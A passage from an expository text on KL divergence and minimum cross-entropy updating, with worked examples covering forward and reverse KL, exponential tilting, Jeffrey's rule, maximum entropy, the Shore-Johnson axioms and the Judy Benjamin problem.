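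Hobson and Cheng prove that the KL divergences of successive updates add when each new piece of information supplements the earlier ones, provided that the information consists of stated averages and each update moves to the distribution with the smallest divergence. They also claim that the divergences add only under these conditions, but they do not prove this.

The total divergence of the steps can also be less than the divergence of the direct move. This could not happen with a distance, because by the triangle inequality a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For a coin whose probability of heads moves from 50% to 10%, the direct divergence is 0.368 nats, but going by way of 30% gives a total of 0.199, and four equal steps give 0.104. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so halving a step cuts its divergence to about a quarter. With enough steps,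 the total can be as close to zero as one likes. A limit on the divergence of each step therefore does not limit how far a model can move in total, which matters for the KL penalties used in training.

Ordinary Bayesian learning can also break the triangle inequality. Guardiola and Elsalloukh, in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Learning*, estimated the sex ratio of an imaginary species from four batches of ten animals, starting from a uniform prior. The batches contained four, three, four and one animals of the sex they were counting. The successive gains were 0.580, 0.144, 0.041 and 0.326 nats. They add up to 1.091 nats, less than the divergence of 1.239 nats from the uniform prior to the final posterior. The gains shrank over the first three batches as the estimate settled, but the unusual fourth batch produced a gain about eight times as large as the third.

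Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, propose a measure that does add. They average every step under one fixed distribution r, which represents the best current understanding of the truth. For successive distributions q₀, q₁ and q₂,

Σ r(x) log [q₁(x)/q₀(x)] + Σ r(x) log [q₂(x)/q₁(x)] = Σ r(x) log [q₂(x)/q₀(x)],

because q₁ cancels. The price is that a gain can be negative. In their example, a classifier gave a probability of 95.2% that an image showed a handwritten 0, but someone had labeled it as a 3. If the label were right, the move from ten equally likely digits to the classifier's prediction would have gained −7.11 bits. After correction of the label, the gain was 3.25 bits. The ordinary KL divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution was 3.02 bits in both cases, because it does not depend on the label.

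Their measure seems better for judging past updates, since it distinguishes changes toward the truth from changes away from it. But its value depends on r, so it cannot give a fixed cost at the time of the update.

### Changing the variable leaves the divergence alone

The entropy of a rod's length depended on whether the engineer measured it in metres or centimetres, but KL divergence did not. KL divergence stays the same under any one-to-one change of variable, even one that stretches some parts of the range more than others. The change multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

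Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. Someone first thinks all volumes up to 1 cubic metre are equally likely, and later decides that all side lengths are. In terms of the side x, the old density is 3x² and the new one is 1, so

D(new‖old) = −∫ ln (3x²) dx = 2 − ln 3 = 0.901 nats,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. In terms of the volume y = x³, the old density is 1 and the new one is ⅓y^(−2/3), and the answer is again 0.901. The entropy of the new distribution, by contrast, is 0 for the side and −0.901 for the volume. Hobson and Cheng use the same densities and change of variable to argue for building information theory on KL divergence instead of entropy.

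The change has to be one-to-one. If the factory records only whether a cube's side is longer than half a metre, cubes of different sizes get the same record. The chance of the longer category is 7/8 under the old model and 1/2 under the new one, and the divergence falls to 0.41 nats.

### Why the two directions differ

Kullback's later textbook compares the distribution (9/25, 12/25, 4/25) with a uniform one. The first gives the chances of 0, 1 or 2 successes in two independent trials, each with a 40% chance of success. The table shows how much each outcome contributes to the divergence, in nats.

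| Successes | Probability in two trials | Uniform probability | Contribution to D(trials‖uniform) | Contribution to D(uniform‖trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.333 | 0.028 | −0.026 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.333 | 0.175 | −0.122 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.333 | −0.117 | 0.245 |
| Total | | | 0.085 | 0.097 |

Reversing the direction changes both the sign of each logarithm and its weight. The largest mismatch is at two successes, where one probability is about twice the other. When the results come from the uniform distribution, this outcome occurs a third of the time, and its surprisal is much higher under a model based on the trials than under the correct model. When the results come from the trials, it occurs only 16% of the time, and its surprisal is lower under the uniform model than under the correct one.

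D(new‖old) and D(old‖new) differ more when one distribution makes an outcome very rare. If a coin's chance of heads goes from 50% to one in a million, D(new‖old) is just under 1 bit. D(old‖new) is about 9 bits, because half the tosses land heads under the old distribution and each head has a surprisal of about 20 bits under the new one.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of X from Y, with X written first, is the average extra surprise in seeing X when one expected Y, because the outcomes follow X. The direction is easy to reverse in words. *Why is Kullback-Leibler divergence not a distance?* describes it as the average surprise in seeing Y when one expected X, though the article's calculations are correct. For example, for the densities e^(−x) and xe^(−x), it finds 0.577 nats when outcomes follow the first and 0.423 when they follow the second. The two directions give the same value for two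 bell curves of equal width.

### Fitting one peak to two

The direction of KL divergence matters most when no available model can match the target. Forward KL, D(target‖model), averages over outcomes from the target, while reverse KL, D(model‖target), averages over outcomes from the model.

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves centered at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model must be a single bell curve. The best model under forward KL has the target's mean, 0, and its variance, 1 + 3² = 10, so its standard deviation is 3.16. The table compares this broad curve with a narrow one that copies the right-hand peak. The values are in nats.

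| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad curve: mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL heavily penalizes the narrow curve because half the target's outcomes come from the left-hand peak, where the narrow curve has almost no density. Reverse KL averages only over the model's outcomes, and the narrow curve almost never produces one near −3. The narrow curve's penalty is then close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the target has only half its density around the right-hand peak.

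The broad curve does worse under reverse KL because it puts too much probability between the peaks. About 25% of its outcomes fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2% of the target's. Its density is highest at 0, where it is 28 times the target's. Sampling from the broad curve would give many examples that the target rarely produces, while sampling from the narrow curve would give realistic examples but miss half the range.

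The best bell curve under reverse KL is very close to the narrow one, and its mirror image at −3 is just as good. An algorithm that improves the model in small steps may end at either, depending on where it starts.

But minimizing reverse KL can also produce a curve that covers both peaks. If the peaks are at −2 and 2, the region between them is less improbable, and a curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of about 2 has a reverse KL of only 0.23 nats, compared with 0.63 for a copy of one peak. Reverse KL is lower for a single peak only when the gap between the peaks is so deep that covering it adds more to the divergence than leaving out one peak.

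## How does minimum cross-entropy updating work?

Suppose someone thinks the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and then learns from a reliable source that the average outcome is 2.5. The old probabilities give an average of 2, so they must be wrong, but many others give 2.5. If outcome 1 has probability a, then outcome 2 must have probability 0.5 − 2a and outcome 3 must have probability 0.5 + a, where a can be anything from 0 to 0.25.

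Solomon Kullback, whose name is the K in KL divergence, proposed that, of all the distributions that satisfy the new information, we take the one that is hardest to tell apart from the old one. If q is the old distribution, this means choosing the p with the smallest D(p‖q), because D(p‖q) is the average evidence per observation for p over q when p is true. The table gives this divergence for five of the candidates.

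| Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Divergence from the old distribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.253 |
| 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.197 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.297 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.536 |

The middle row has the smallest possible divergence for an average of 2.5. Data from the first row's distribution would provide about twice as much evidence per observation against the old probabilities as data from the middle row's. The first row also gives outcome 1 zero probability, although the new information doesn't require that. Kullback's rule is meant to change the old probabilities only as far as the new information requires. Researchers disagree about whether KL divergence is the right measure of that change.

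### Two meanings of "minimum cross-entropy"

Shore and Johnson call D(p‖q) "cross-entropy", a usage they credit to the statistician I. J. Good. When p is fixed, as in training, minimizing D(p‖q) gives the same result as minimizing H(p,q). In updating, the old distribution q is fixed and p varies, so the entropy term in D(p‖q) = H(p,q) − H(p) varies too, and the two minimizations can give different results.

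When the old distribution is uniform, every outcome has a surprisal of ln 3, so H(p,q) is ln 3 for all five rows of the table, and minimizing it doesn't determine which row to use. If the old probabilities were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) instead, H(p,q) would be a linear function of a, with its minimum at one end of the range. Minimizing H(p,q) would then give (0.25, 0, 0.75), which rules out outcome 2 for no reason. Minimizing D(p‖q) would give (0.120, 0.259, 0.620).

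*Properties of cross-entropy minimization* (1981) gives two other names for the principle, "minimum directed divergence" and "minimum discrimination information", either of which would have avoided the confusion.

### Deriving the new probabilities

With three outcomes, there is only one way to adjust the probabilities without changing their total or the average. It is to take some probability 2ε from outcome 2 and give ε each to outcomes 1 and 3, or to do the reverse. Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the ratios of new to old probability. For a tiny ε, the adjustment changes the divergence by about

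ε(ln r₁ − 2 ln r₂ + ln r₃).

At the minimum this must be zero, since otherwise an adjustment in one direction or the other would lower the divergence. Therefore r₂/r₁ = r₃/r₂, which means that each step up the scale multiplies the ratio by the same factor, z. Starting from equal probabilities, the new ones are in the proportions 1 : z : z². For the average to be 2.5, we need

(1 + 2z + 3z²)/(1 + z + z²) = 2.5,

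which simplifies to z² − z − 3 = 0. The positive solution is z = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.303, and dividing 1, z and z² by their sum gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616).

The general case has any number of outcomes, any old distribution q, and a stated average F for some quantity f(x). The usual tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which subtracts a multiple of each condition from the quantity to be minimized:

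Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] − λ[Σ p(x)f(x) − F] − α[Σ p(x) − 1].

At the solution, the slope of this expression with respect to each p(x) is zero:

ln [p(x)/q(x)] + 1 − λf(x) − α = 0.

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = q(x) exp(λf(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(x) exp(λf(x)).

This update, called exponential tilting, multiplies each old probability by exp(λf(x)) and rescales the results to add up to one. A positive λ shifts probability toward outcomes with high values of f, and a negative λ shifts it toward outcomes with low values. In the example, f(x) = x and λ = ln z = 0.834.

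The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the minimum divergence rises with the stated average, so raising the average from 2.5 to 2.51 would add about 0.0083 nats.

The last step is to find the λ that gives the right average. Shore and Johnson show that for outcomes numbered 1 to n, this means solving a polynomial equation. With more than five outcomes there is generally no formula for the solution, so even an ordinary die needs a numerical search. The search is easy because the average always rises as λ increases. If several averages are stated, each needs its own multiplier, and the exponent becomes λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …. In 1978, Shore and Johnson's program typically took 15 seconds of processor time for 500 outcomes and ten constraints.

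Some updates don't require a numerical search. If waiting times have an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes and someone learns that the mean is now 15, the updated distribution is exponential with a mean of 15 minutes. A bell curve updated to a new mean and variance is still a bell curve.

The same method handles bounds. If we learn only that the average outcome is at least 2.5, the updated distribution is the same as for an average of exactly 2.5, because a higher average would require a larger change from the uniform distribution. If we learn that the average is at least 1.5, the uniform distribution stays the same because it already meets that bound.

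Since tilting only multiplies, an outcome with an old probability of zero keeps it, as under Bayes' rule.

### Why there is only one answer

The distributions (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0, 0.75) both have an average of 2.5, and so does the mixture halfway between them, (0.125, 0.25, 0.625). The mixture's divergence from the uniform distribution is 0.198 nats, less than that of either. In general, D(p‖q) is strictly convex in p, so the divergence of a mixture of two different distributions is less than the corresponding average of their divergences. Two different distributions therefore can't tie for the smallest divergence, because their mixture would have a smaller one.

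This argument requires the mixture to satisfy the constraints too. It always does if they are linear, meaning that they fix or bound averages or probabilities. A constraint that fixes only the variance is not linear. Suppose someone who thinks a coin is fair learns that the outcome, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, has a variance of 0.16. The chance of heads must be either 20% or 80%, and both are equally far from 50%. An equal mixture of the two is the fair coin, which has a variance of 0.25 and so does not satisfy the constraint. Stating the mean as well would remove the tie.

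Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proves a stronger result. Let p\* be the tilted distribution. Then every distribution p with the stated average satisfies

D(p‖q) = D(p‖p\*) + D(p\*‖q).

This follows from the logarithm of the tilting formula, ln [p\*(x)/q(x)] = λf(x) − ln Z. Its average is λF − ln Z under every p that gives f the stated average F. That average equals D(p‖q) − D(p‖p\*), which reduces to D(p\*‖q) when p is p\*. Therefore D(p‖q) = D(p‖p\*) + D(p\*‖q), which resembles Pythagoras' theorem with KL divergence in place of squared distance. Since D(p‖p\*) is positive for any p other than p\*, p\* is the unique minimum.

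The identity implies that if the outcomes average 2.5, replacing the uniform distribution with p\* lowers the cross-entropy by exactly 0.197 nats per outcome, whatever their true probabilities are. If the source was wrong and the outcomes are equally likely, the replacement raises the cross-entropy by 0.220 nats per outcome.

There can also be no answer, as when the stated average is 4 but the only outcomes are 1, 2 and 3. A subtler failure can occur when the outcomes have no upper limit. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (Bec, Le Corre and Garivier, 2026) gives the example of an old density proportional to e^(−x)/(1 + x³) for positive x. Tilting by e^(λx) works only up to λ = 1, because beyond that the total probability is infinite. At λ = 1 the mean is exactly 1, so no tilt can reach a stated mean of 2. Many distributions have that mean, but none is closest to the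 old one, because one can always lower the divergence a little by moving a smaller probability further out.

### Learning that an event occurred

The probability of an event is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. New information about probabilities therefore fits the same framework, and the chain rule gives the solution without multipliers.

Divide the outcomes into groups, and suppose someone learns new probabilities for the groups and nothing else. By the chain rule, the divergence is

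D(new group probabilities‖old group probabilities) + the average divergence within the groups.

The new information fixes the first term. The second term is smallest, at zero, when the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. The solution therefore scales all the probabilities in a group by the same factor, so that they add up to the group's new total. This is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

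If the new probability of one group, E, is 1, the probabilities of outcomes outside E drop to zero and those inside keep their proportions, so the update is ordinary Bayesian conditioning on E. The divergence is then −log q(E), the surprisal of E.

*Updating Probabilities* (Caticha and Giffin, 2006) derives both rules from Kullback's principle and credits the result for conditioning to P. M. Williams in 1980. Caticha and Giffin point out that Bayes' theorem by itself only relates a person's old probabilities to one another. Kullback's principle supplies the further step of adopting the old probability given the data as the new probability.

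The derivation works only if the distribution covers both the hypotheses and the data. In the earlier example of a coin that is either fair or double-headed, the old probabilities are 1/4 for a fair coin landing heads, 1/4 for a fair coin landing tails, and 1/2 for a double-headed coin landing heads. Seeing a head raises the probability of heads from 3/4 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of both heads outcomes by 4/3 gives 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the double-headed one, the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives.

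Now suppose the observer glimpses the coin in poor light and is only 80% sure it landed heads. Jeffrey's rule gives the fair coin a probability of 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.467. The 80% must be the observer's final probability of heads, after combining the glimpse with what they already believed.

### Maximum entropy

If the old distribution gives each of n outcomes the same probability, then D(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so the distribution with the highest entropy has the smallest divergence. Choosing that distribution is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 for assigning probabilities from stated averages. The answer (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) is therefore also the maximum entropy distribution with an average of 2.5. Jaynes applied the principle to physics and showed that, given a system's average energy, it produces the exponential formula that physicists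 already used for systems at a fixed temperature.

Jaynes described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Shore and Johnson also quote V. E. Beneš, who used the method to study telephone traffic and called it "a reasonable and systematic way of throwing up our hands".

For continuous quantities, the result of maximizing entropy depends on the choice of variable. For the factory's cubes, it makes either all side lengths or all volumes equally likely, depending on which variable is used. Minimum cross-entropy updating gives the same answer in either variable, but only because someone has already chosen the old distribution, which at least makes the choice explicit.

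### When the order of updates matters

Suppose the person in the first example learns that the average outcome is 2.5, and later learns that outcome 2 has a probability of 0.4. The table shows the results of updating on the two facts in each order and on both together.

| Updates from equal probabilities | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average, then the probability | 0.095 | 0.400 | 0.505 | 2.41 |
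| The probability, then the average | 0.093 | 0.314 | 0.593 | 2.50 |
| Both together | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 2.50 |

Updating on one fact at a time breaks the constraint from the earlier step. Giffin and Caticha (2007) argue in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* that this is not a defect, because updating on facts in sequence and imposing them together correspond to different information. The later update should use only the new fact if it replaces the old one, and both facts if the old one still holds.

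In the second case, the person can impose both facts on the intermediate distribution instead of going back to the original one, because Csiszar proves that the result is the same. Another method is to impose the constraints in turn, repeatedly. Csiszar proves that this converges to the result of imposing them all at once if the number of outcomes is finite and some distribution with finite divergence from the old one satisfies all the constraints. Statisticians use a version of this method, called iterative proportional fitting, to adjust a table of counts to known row and column totals.

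This problem does not arise with ordinary observations. Seeing a second coin toss does not undo the observation of the first, so the order of the two updates makes no difference.

### Combining observations with a stated average

Giffin and Caticha also work out what happens when someone has both observed data and a stated average. Let θ be the unknown quantity, such as a coin's chance of heads, and let f(θ) be the quantity with the stated average. Imposing both constraints together gives

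new p(θ) ∝ old p(θ) × P(data|θ) × exp(βf(θ)).

This is Bayes' rule with an extra exponential factor. The multiplier β depends on the data because the stated average must hold after updating on the data.

Suppose a box holds coins of three kinds, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. Someone draws a coin, thinks the three kinds are equally likely, and then learns that the average chance of heads in the box is 62.5%. This is the first example on a different scale, so the new probabilities are again (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). The coin then lands tails. Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to (0.232, 0.357, 0.411), and the expected chance of heads falls to 54.5%. This drop below 62.5% seems right, because the 62.5% was an average for the box, while the toss is evidence about this particular coin.

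But suppose the 62.5% is an expert's estimate for this coin, made after seeing the toss, and the person decides to adopt it. The average must then hold after the tail as well. Imposing the toss result and the average together gives (0.105, 0.291, 0.605). Updating on the toss first and then imposing the average gives the same result, because tilting keeps the probability that the coin landed heads at zero.

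Giffin and Caticha give the example of a factory that makes loaded dice, on which a 2 is on average twice as likely as a 5. A customer who buys one die and tosses it should use the factory's average first and the tosses second, as with the coin from the box. They say an engineer who tosses randomly chosen dice to learn about the whole factory should instead impose both constraints together.

The engineer's case is less convincing. If θ stands for the factory's average chances, then a 2 is exactly twice as likely as a 5 under the true θ. The engineer could rule out every θ for which this is false. This is ordinary conditioning, and it uses more of the information than constraining the average of θ does.

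Giffin (2007), in *Updating Probabilities*, considers a company that ships boxes of balls labeled 1, 2 and 3, with an average label of 2.3 over all boxes. A sample of 20 balls from one box contains eleven 1s, two 2s and seven 3s, an average of 1.8. If all proportions are equally likely beforehand, updating on the sample and the company's average together gives expected proportions of 0.294, 0.112 and 0.594. Giffin compares this with tilting the sample frequencies directly to match the company's average, which gives 0.302, 0.097 and 0.602. He prefers the first method because it allows for the uncertainty in a small sample.

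The two answers are close because both force the average up to 2.3. But the 2.3 describes all the boxes and the sample came from only one, so this looks like the customer's problem rather than the engineer's. Using the company's average first and the sample second gives an expected average of about 1.9 for the box. The choice between the two procedures matters much more here than the allowance for a small sample.

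### Using a different divergence

Much of this procedure also works with other measures of difference, such as the f-divergences that Bec and colleagues study. These have the form Σ q(x) φ(p(x)/q(x)), where φ is strictly convex and φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t ln t gives D(p‖q), and φ(t) = −ln t gives the reverse, D(q‖p). The derivation with multipliers is the same, except that the slope of φ at p(x)/q(x), rather than the logarithm of that ratio, must equal a constant plus λf(x). If a minimum exists, it is still unique.

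Minimizing D(q‖p) in the first example gives (0.137, 0.226, 0.637), which also has an average of 2.5. The reciprocals of these probabilities, 7.29, 4.43 and 1.57, fall by equal amounts, whereas tilting makes each probability the same multiple of the one before.

Bec and colleagues ask which of these divergences is best for reconstructing an unknown distribution from a few of its averages. Some reinforcement learning methods do this to estimate the full distribution of future rewards. Any f-divergence can produce a reconstruction with the right averages. With KL divergence, the reconstruction p\* is also the tilt of q that best approximates the unknown distribution u, as measured by D(u‖p). Bec and colleagues prove that, among f-divergences with a twice continuously differentiable φ, only KL divergence has this property whichever averages are known. The same property connects updating with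 maximum likelihood.

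## Is minimum cross-entropy the right rule for updating?

Kullback's rule minimizes D(new‖old), but we could also choose the nearest distribution by minimizing D(old‖new). This leads to different probabilities that also satisfy the constraint, so we need a reason to prefer one of the two.

The best-known argument for Kullback's rule is that any other rule can give two different answers to the same problem. Critics reply that the proof of this claim assumes too much, and that Kullback's rule gives strange answers in some simple cases.

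### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Hobson and Cheng's five properties describe a measure of information gain. Someone can accept that measure and still ask why an update should minimize it, as Shore and Johnson pointed out. They therefore placed their requirements on the update itself. All four express the idea that different ways of solving a problem should lead to the same answer:

- **Uniqueness.** The update gives a single answer. This forbids a rule that leaves two distributions tied.
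- **Invariance.** The answer does not depend on the choice of variable. This forbids maximizing the entropy of a density, which gave different answers for the side and the volume of the factory's cubes.
- **System independence.** If someone receives separate information about two independent systems, they can update on each system alone or on both together. This forbids a rule that creates a connection between the systems.
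- **Subset independence.** If the information concerns one group of outcomes, someone can update the probabilities within that group alone or as part of the full distribution. For example, after learning the average age of the women in a town, they should not need to know the men's ages to update the women's.

Shore and Johnson considered rules that choose the new distribution by minimizing some function of the old and new distributions, given stated averages or bounds on averages. They proved that minimizing D(new‖old) satisfies all four axioms, and that any other function that does so must always have its minimum at the same distribution, as the square of the divergence does.

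### Does the independence axiom leave only one rule?

The third axiom is the disputed one. Suppose someone thinks that rain in Oslo and rain in Lima are independent and that each has a 50% chance. One reliable source then says that the chance of rain in Oslo is 80%, and another says the same about Lima. The table shows the joint probabilities that three rules give, where p is the new distribution and q is the old one.

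| Quantity minimized | Rain in both | Only Oslo | Only Lima | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(p‖q) | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| D(q‖p) | 0.671 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Σ p(x)²/q(x) | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

Neither source gave any information about a connection between the cities, but only the first rule keeps rain in Oslo and rain in Lima independent. Under the second, the chance of rain in Lima is 84% if it rains in Oslo and 64% if it doesn't. Under the third, rain in Lima is certain if Oslo is dry.

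Shore and Johnson's proof assumes that the new distribution must keep the systems independent in such a case. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, argue that this goes beyond the axiom as worded, because having no information about an interaction is not the same as knowing that there isn't one. They call the stronger assumption "strong system independence". *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) also draws this distinction and finds that the weaker axiom allows a family of rules.

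S. N. Karbelkar and the philosopher Jos Uffink had raised the objection earlier. Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concluded that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. In the notation of Caticha and Giffin, the remaining rules minimize

[Σ p(x)^(η+1) q(x)^(−η) − 1] / [η(η + 1)],

where η can be any fixed number. As η approaches 0, this becomes D(p‖q), and as η approaches −1, it becomes D(q‖p). The third rule in the table has η = 1.

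Shore and Johnson's stronger assumption seems reasonable for updating. The person in the example already believed that rain in the two cities was independent, and nothing they learned gave them a reason to change that belief. The objection is stronger against maximum entropy, where the uniform distribution may represent only a lack of information, because not knowing whether two systems interact is different from believing that they don't.

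Jizba and Korbel also give an example from quantum physics, in which maximum entropy infers that two particles are entangled, meaning that they are correlated in a way that separately prepared particles cannot be. For some measured values, an unentangled state would fit the data equally well. The example is a good reason not to trust the inferred state, but it is a poor test of the axiom because the measurement involves both particles jointly and so does not provide separate information about each.

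### Caticha and Giffin's appeal to thermodynamics

Caticha and Giffin try to recover a unique rule from a weaker axiom. Under this axiom, someone who knows that two systems are independent imposes independence as an extra constraint. In the rain example, this leaves only the first row of the table, whichever rule the person uses. Caticha and Giffin prove that the weaker axiom still restricts the rules to the family above, and then choose η in two steps.

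They first argue that η must be the same for every system. Suppose a system on Earth requires one value and an independent system in a distant galaxy requires another. An inference about both systems together uses a single η, and it agrees with the separate inferences only if all three values are equal. Any other system that is independent of the distant one must also require that value.

The second step is empirical. Jaynes showed that the standard formulas of statistical mechanics follow from η = 0, and those formulas work for physical, chemical and biological systems at or near thermal equilibrium. If η is universal and equals 0 for these systems, it must equal 0 everywhere.

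The first step requires a single rule that applies to every system and every combination of systems. Caticha and Giffin state this as a condition, and someone who thinks different problems need different rules can reject it. Jizba and Korbel argue that other members of the family suit strongly correlated systems, including the particles produced in high-energy proton collisions. If they are right about even one such system, no single η works for every system.

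The evidence from thermodynamics is also less specific than it seems. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) reviews results showing that different entropies can lead to the same distribution when combined with different constraints. The success of the exponential formula therefore supports η = 0 only together with a constraint on average energy. A gas also has so many particles that nearly all its arrangements with a given energy have almost the same proportions of fast and slow particles. Counting arrangements can explain the formula without any general principle about how people should change their beliefs. Thermodynamics gives good reason to use the rule for large physical systems, but much less reason to use it for a single message from an informant.

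### The Judy Benjamin problem

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced such a case in 1981, based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is a soldier in the Blue Army who gets lost during a war game. The area is half Blue territory and half Red, and each half is divided into a headquarters area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four quadrants a probability of 1/4. She then reaches her own headquarters by radio. The officer cannot be sure where she is, but says that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Red headquarters area, and then the radio fails.

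Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, report that audiences overwhelmingly told van Fraassen that Judy's probability of being in Blue territory should stay at 1/2 after the message. The message seems to be only about where she would be within Red.

Minimizing D(new‖old) gives a different answer. Let r be the new probability of Red. The chain rule splits the divergence, in nats, into

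[r ln 2r + (1 − r) ln 2(1 − r)] + 0.131r.

The part in brackets is the divergence that comes from changing the probability of Red from 1/2 to r. The number 0.131 is the divergence between the new split within Red, (3/4, 1/4), and the old one, (1/2, 1/2). KL divergence averages over the new distribution, so 0.131 is multiplied by r, and Judy can reduce this term by making Red less likely.

A small reduction in r is worthwhile because the part in brackets is flat at r = 1/2. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives

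ln [r/(1 − r)] = −0.131,

so r = 0.467 and the probability of Blue is 0.533. The saving is small. The total divergence is 0.0633 nats, compared with 0.0654 if Blue stays at 1/2.

Minimizing D(old‖new) leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. The average is now over the old distribution, so the term for the change in the split within Red has a weight of 1/2 whatever r is. Only the term for the change in the probability of Red depends on r, and it reaches its minimum of zero at r = 1/2.

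The third rule from the rain example gives 0.556. All three rules give unique answers, do not depend on the choice of variable, and satisfy subset independence. So only the disputed axiom about independent systems separates 0.533 from 1/2 in Shore and Johnson's proof, and that axiom has no obvious connection with Judy's problem. None of the axioms requires the probability of Blue to stay the same if the message seems irrelevant to it.

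The next table shows what minimizing D(new‖old) gives for other messages.

| Odds on headquarters, if in Red | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.591 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.654 |
| Certain | 0.667 |

Van Fraassen's main argument against the popular answer is based on the last row. There, Judy learns that if she is in Red, she is certain to be in the headquarters area. This rules out Red's Second Company area and leaves three equally likely quadrants, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue becomes 2/3. Minimizing D(new‖old) approaches this answer smoothly. Someone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for every other message has to explain either why it suddenly jumps to 2/3 or why ordinary conditioning is wrong in the last case.

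But the table also shows that, strangely, any message except even odds makes Blue more likely. Odds of 1 to 3 have the same effect as 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 the same effect as 99 to 1. If Judy knows that the officer is about to state odds, she can predict the direction of the change before hearing them.

### Keeping Blue at one half

In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) defend the popular answer. They think Judy should adopt the 3 to 1 odds within Red, keep her other beliefs about each remaining region, and leave the probability of Red unchanged. Jeffrey's rule then gives 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. Minimizing D(old‖new) gives the same result.

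Douven and Romeijn also question the step from "if you are in Red, you are in headquarters" to simply ruling out a quadrant. In their example, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel and can go inside if it rains. Marian then learns that a wedding party has booked the indoor area in case of rain, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks there. Sarah rules out drinks there in the rain, but she has no reason to think rain is less likely. But conditioning only on "rain and drinks" being false would lower her probability of rain.

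In other cases, learning an "if" statement should change the probability of the "if" part. Kate thinks Henry might have robbed a jeweller but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry was the robber, he was also the killer, she becomes less confident that he was the robber. Douven and Romeijn accept this and suggest a more flexible rule, with weights for how firmly someone holds each belief. They admit that choosing the weights may be a matter of skill. This seems sensible, but it means the stated constraint and the old probabilities are not enough to determine the new probabilities.

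McCutcheon's *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* finds an inconsistency in always keeping the probability of the "if" part fixed. Suppose the officer has ruled out Red Second Company but nothing else. The officer could report this by saying that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly in headquarters. Keeping the probability of Red fixed then leaves Blue at 1/2. The officer could also say that if she is not in Red headquarters, she is certainly not in Red Second Company. Keeping the probability of Red headquarters fixed at 1/4 then raises Blue to 3/4. The officer would send either message in exactly the same circumstances, so the answer depends on the wording.

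Minimizing D(old‖new) also has problems as a general updating rule. As the rain example showed, it can make independent systems dependent. D(old‖new) is infinite whenever the new distribution rules out something that was possible before, so minimizing it gives ordinary conditioning only as a limit.

### Conditioning on the message itself

Grove and Halpern think Judy should treat the message as evidence about what the officer at headquarters believes. She does not know what probabilities the officer gives to the four quadrants. They assume she initially treats all possible sets of four probabilities as equally likely, and that the officer always reports the odds within Red. She then learns from the message that the officer's odds are close to 3 to 1, and she can condition on that in the usual way.

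Under these assumptions, the officer's probability for Blue is independent of the officer's odds within Red. Learning the odds therefore doesn't change Judy's expectation of the officer's probability for Blue. Because she trusts the officer, her own probability for Blue equals that expectation, so it stays at 1/2.

This approach also explains the conflict over the extreme message by showing that two messages that look the same in the limit can support different conclusions. Suppose Judy learns that the officer's probability for Red Second Company is below some tiny number. One possible reason is that the officer is almost certain she is in Blue, which would make both Red quadrants unlikely. The message therefore raises her probability for Blue, which approaches 2/3 as the number shrinks. If she learns instead that the officer gives Red Second Company only a tiny share of Red's probability,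 her probability for Blue stays at 1/2.

The answer of 1/2 depends on the assumed distribution of the officer's beliefs. McCutcheon points out that under this distribution, the officer's probability for Blue is over 390 times as likely to be between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001. That is unrealistic if headquarters might have strong evidence that she is in Red.

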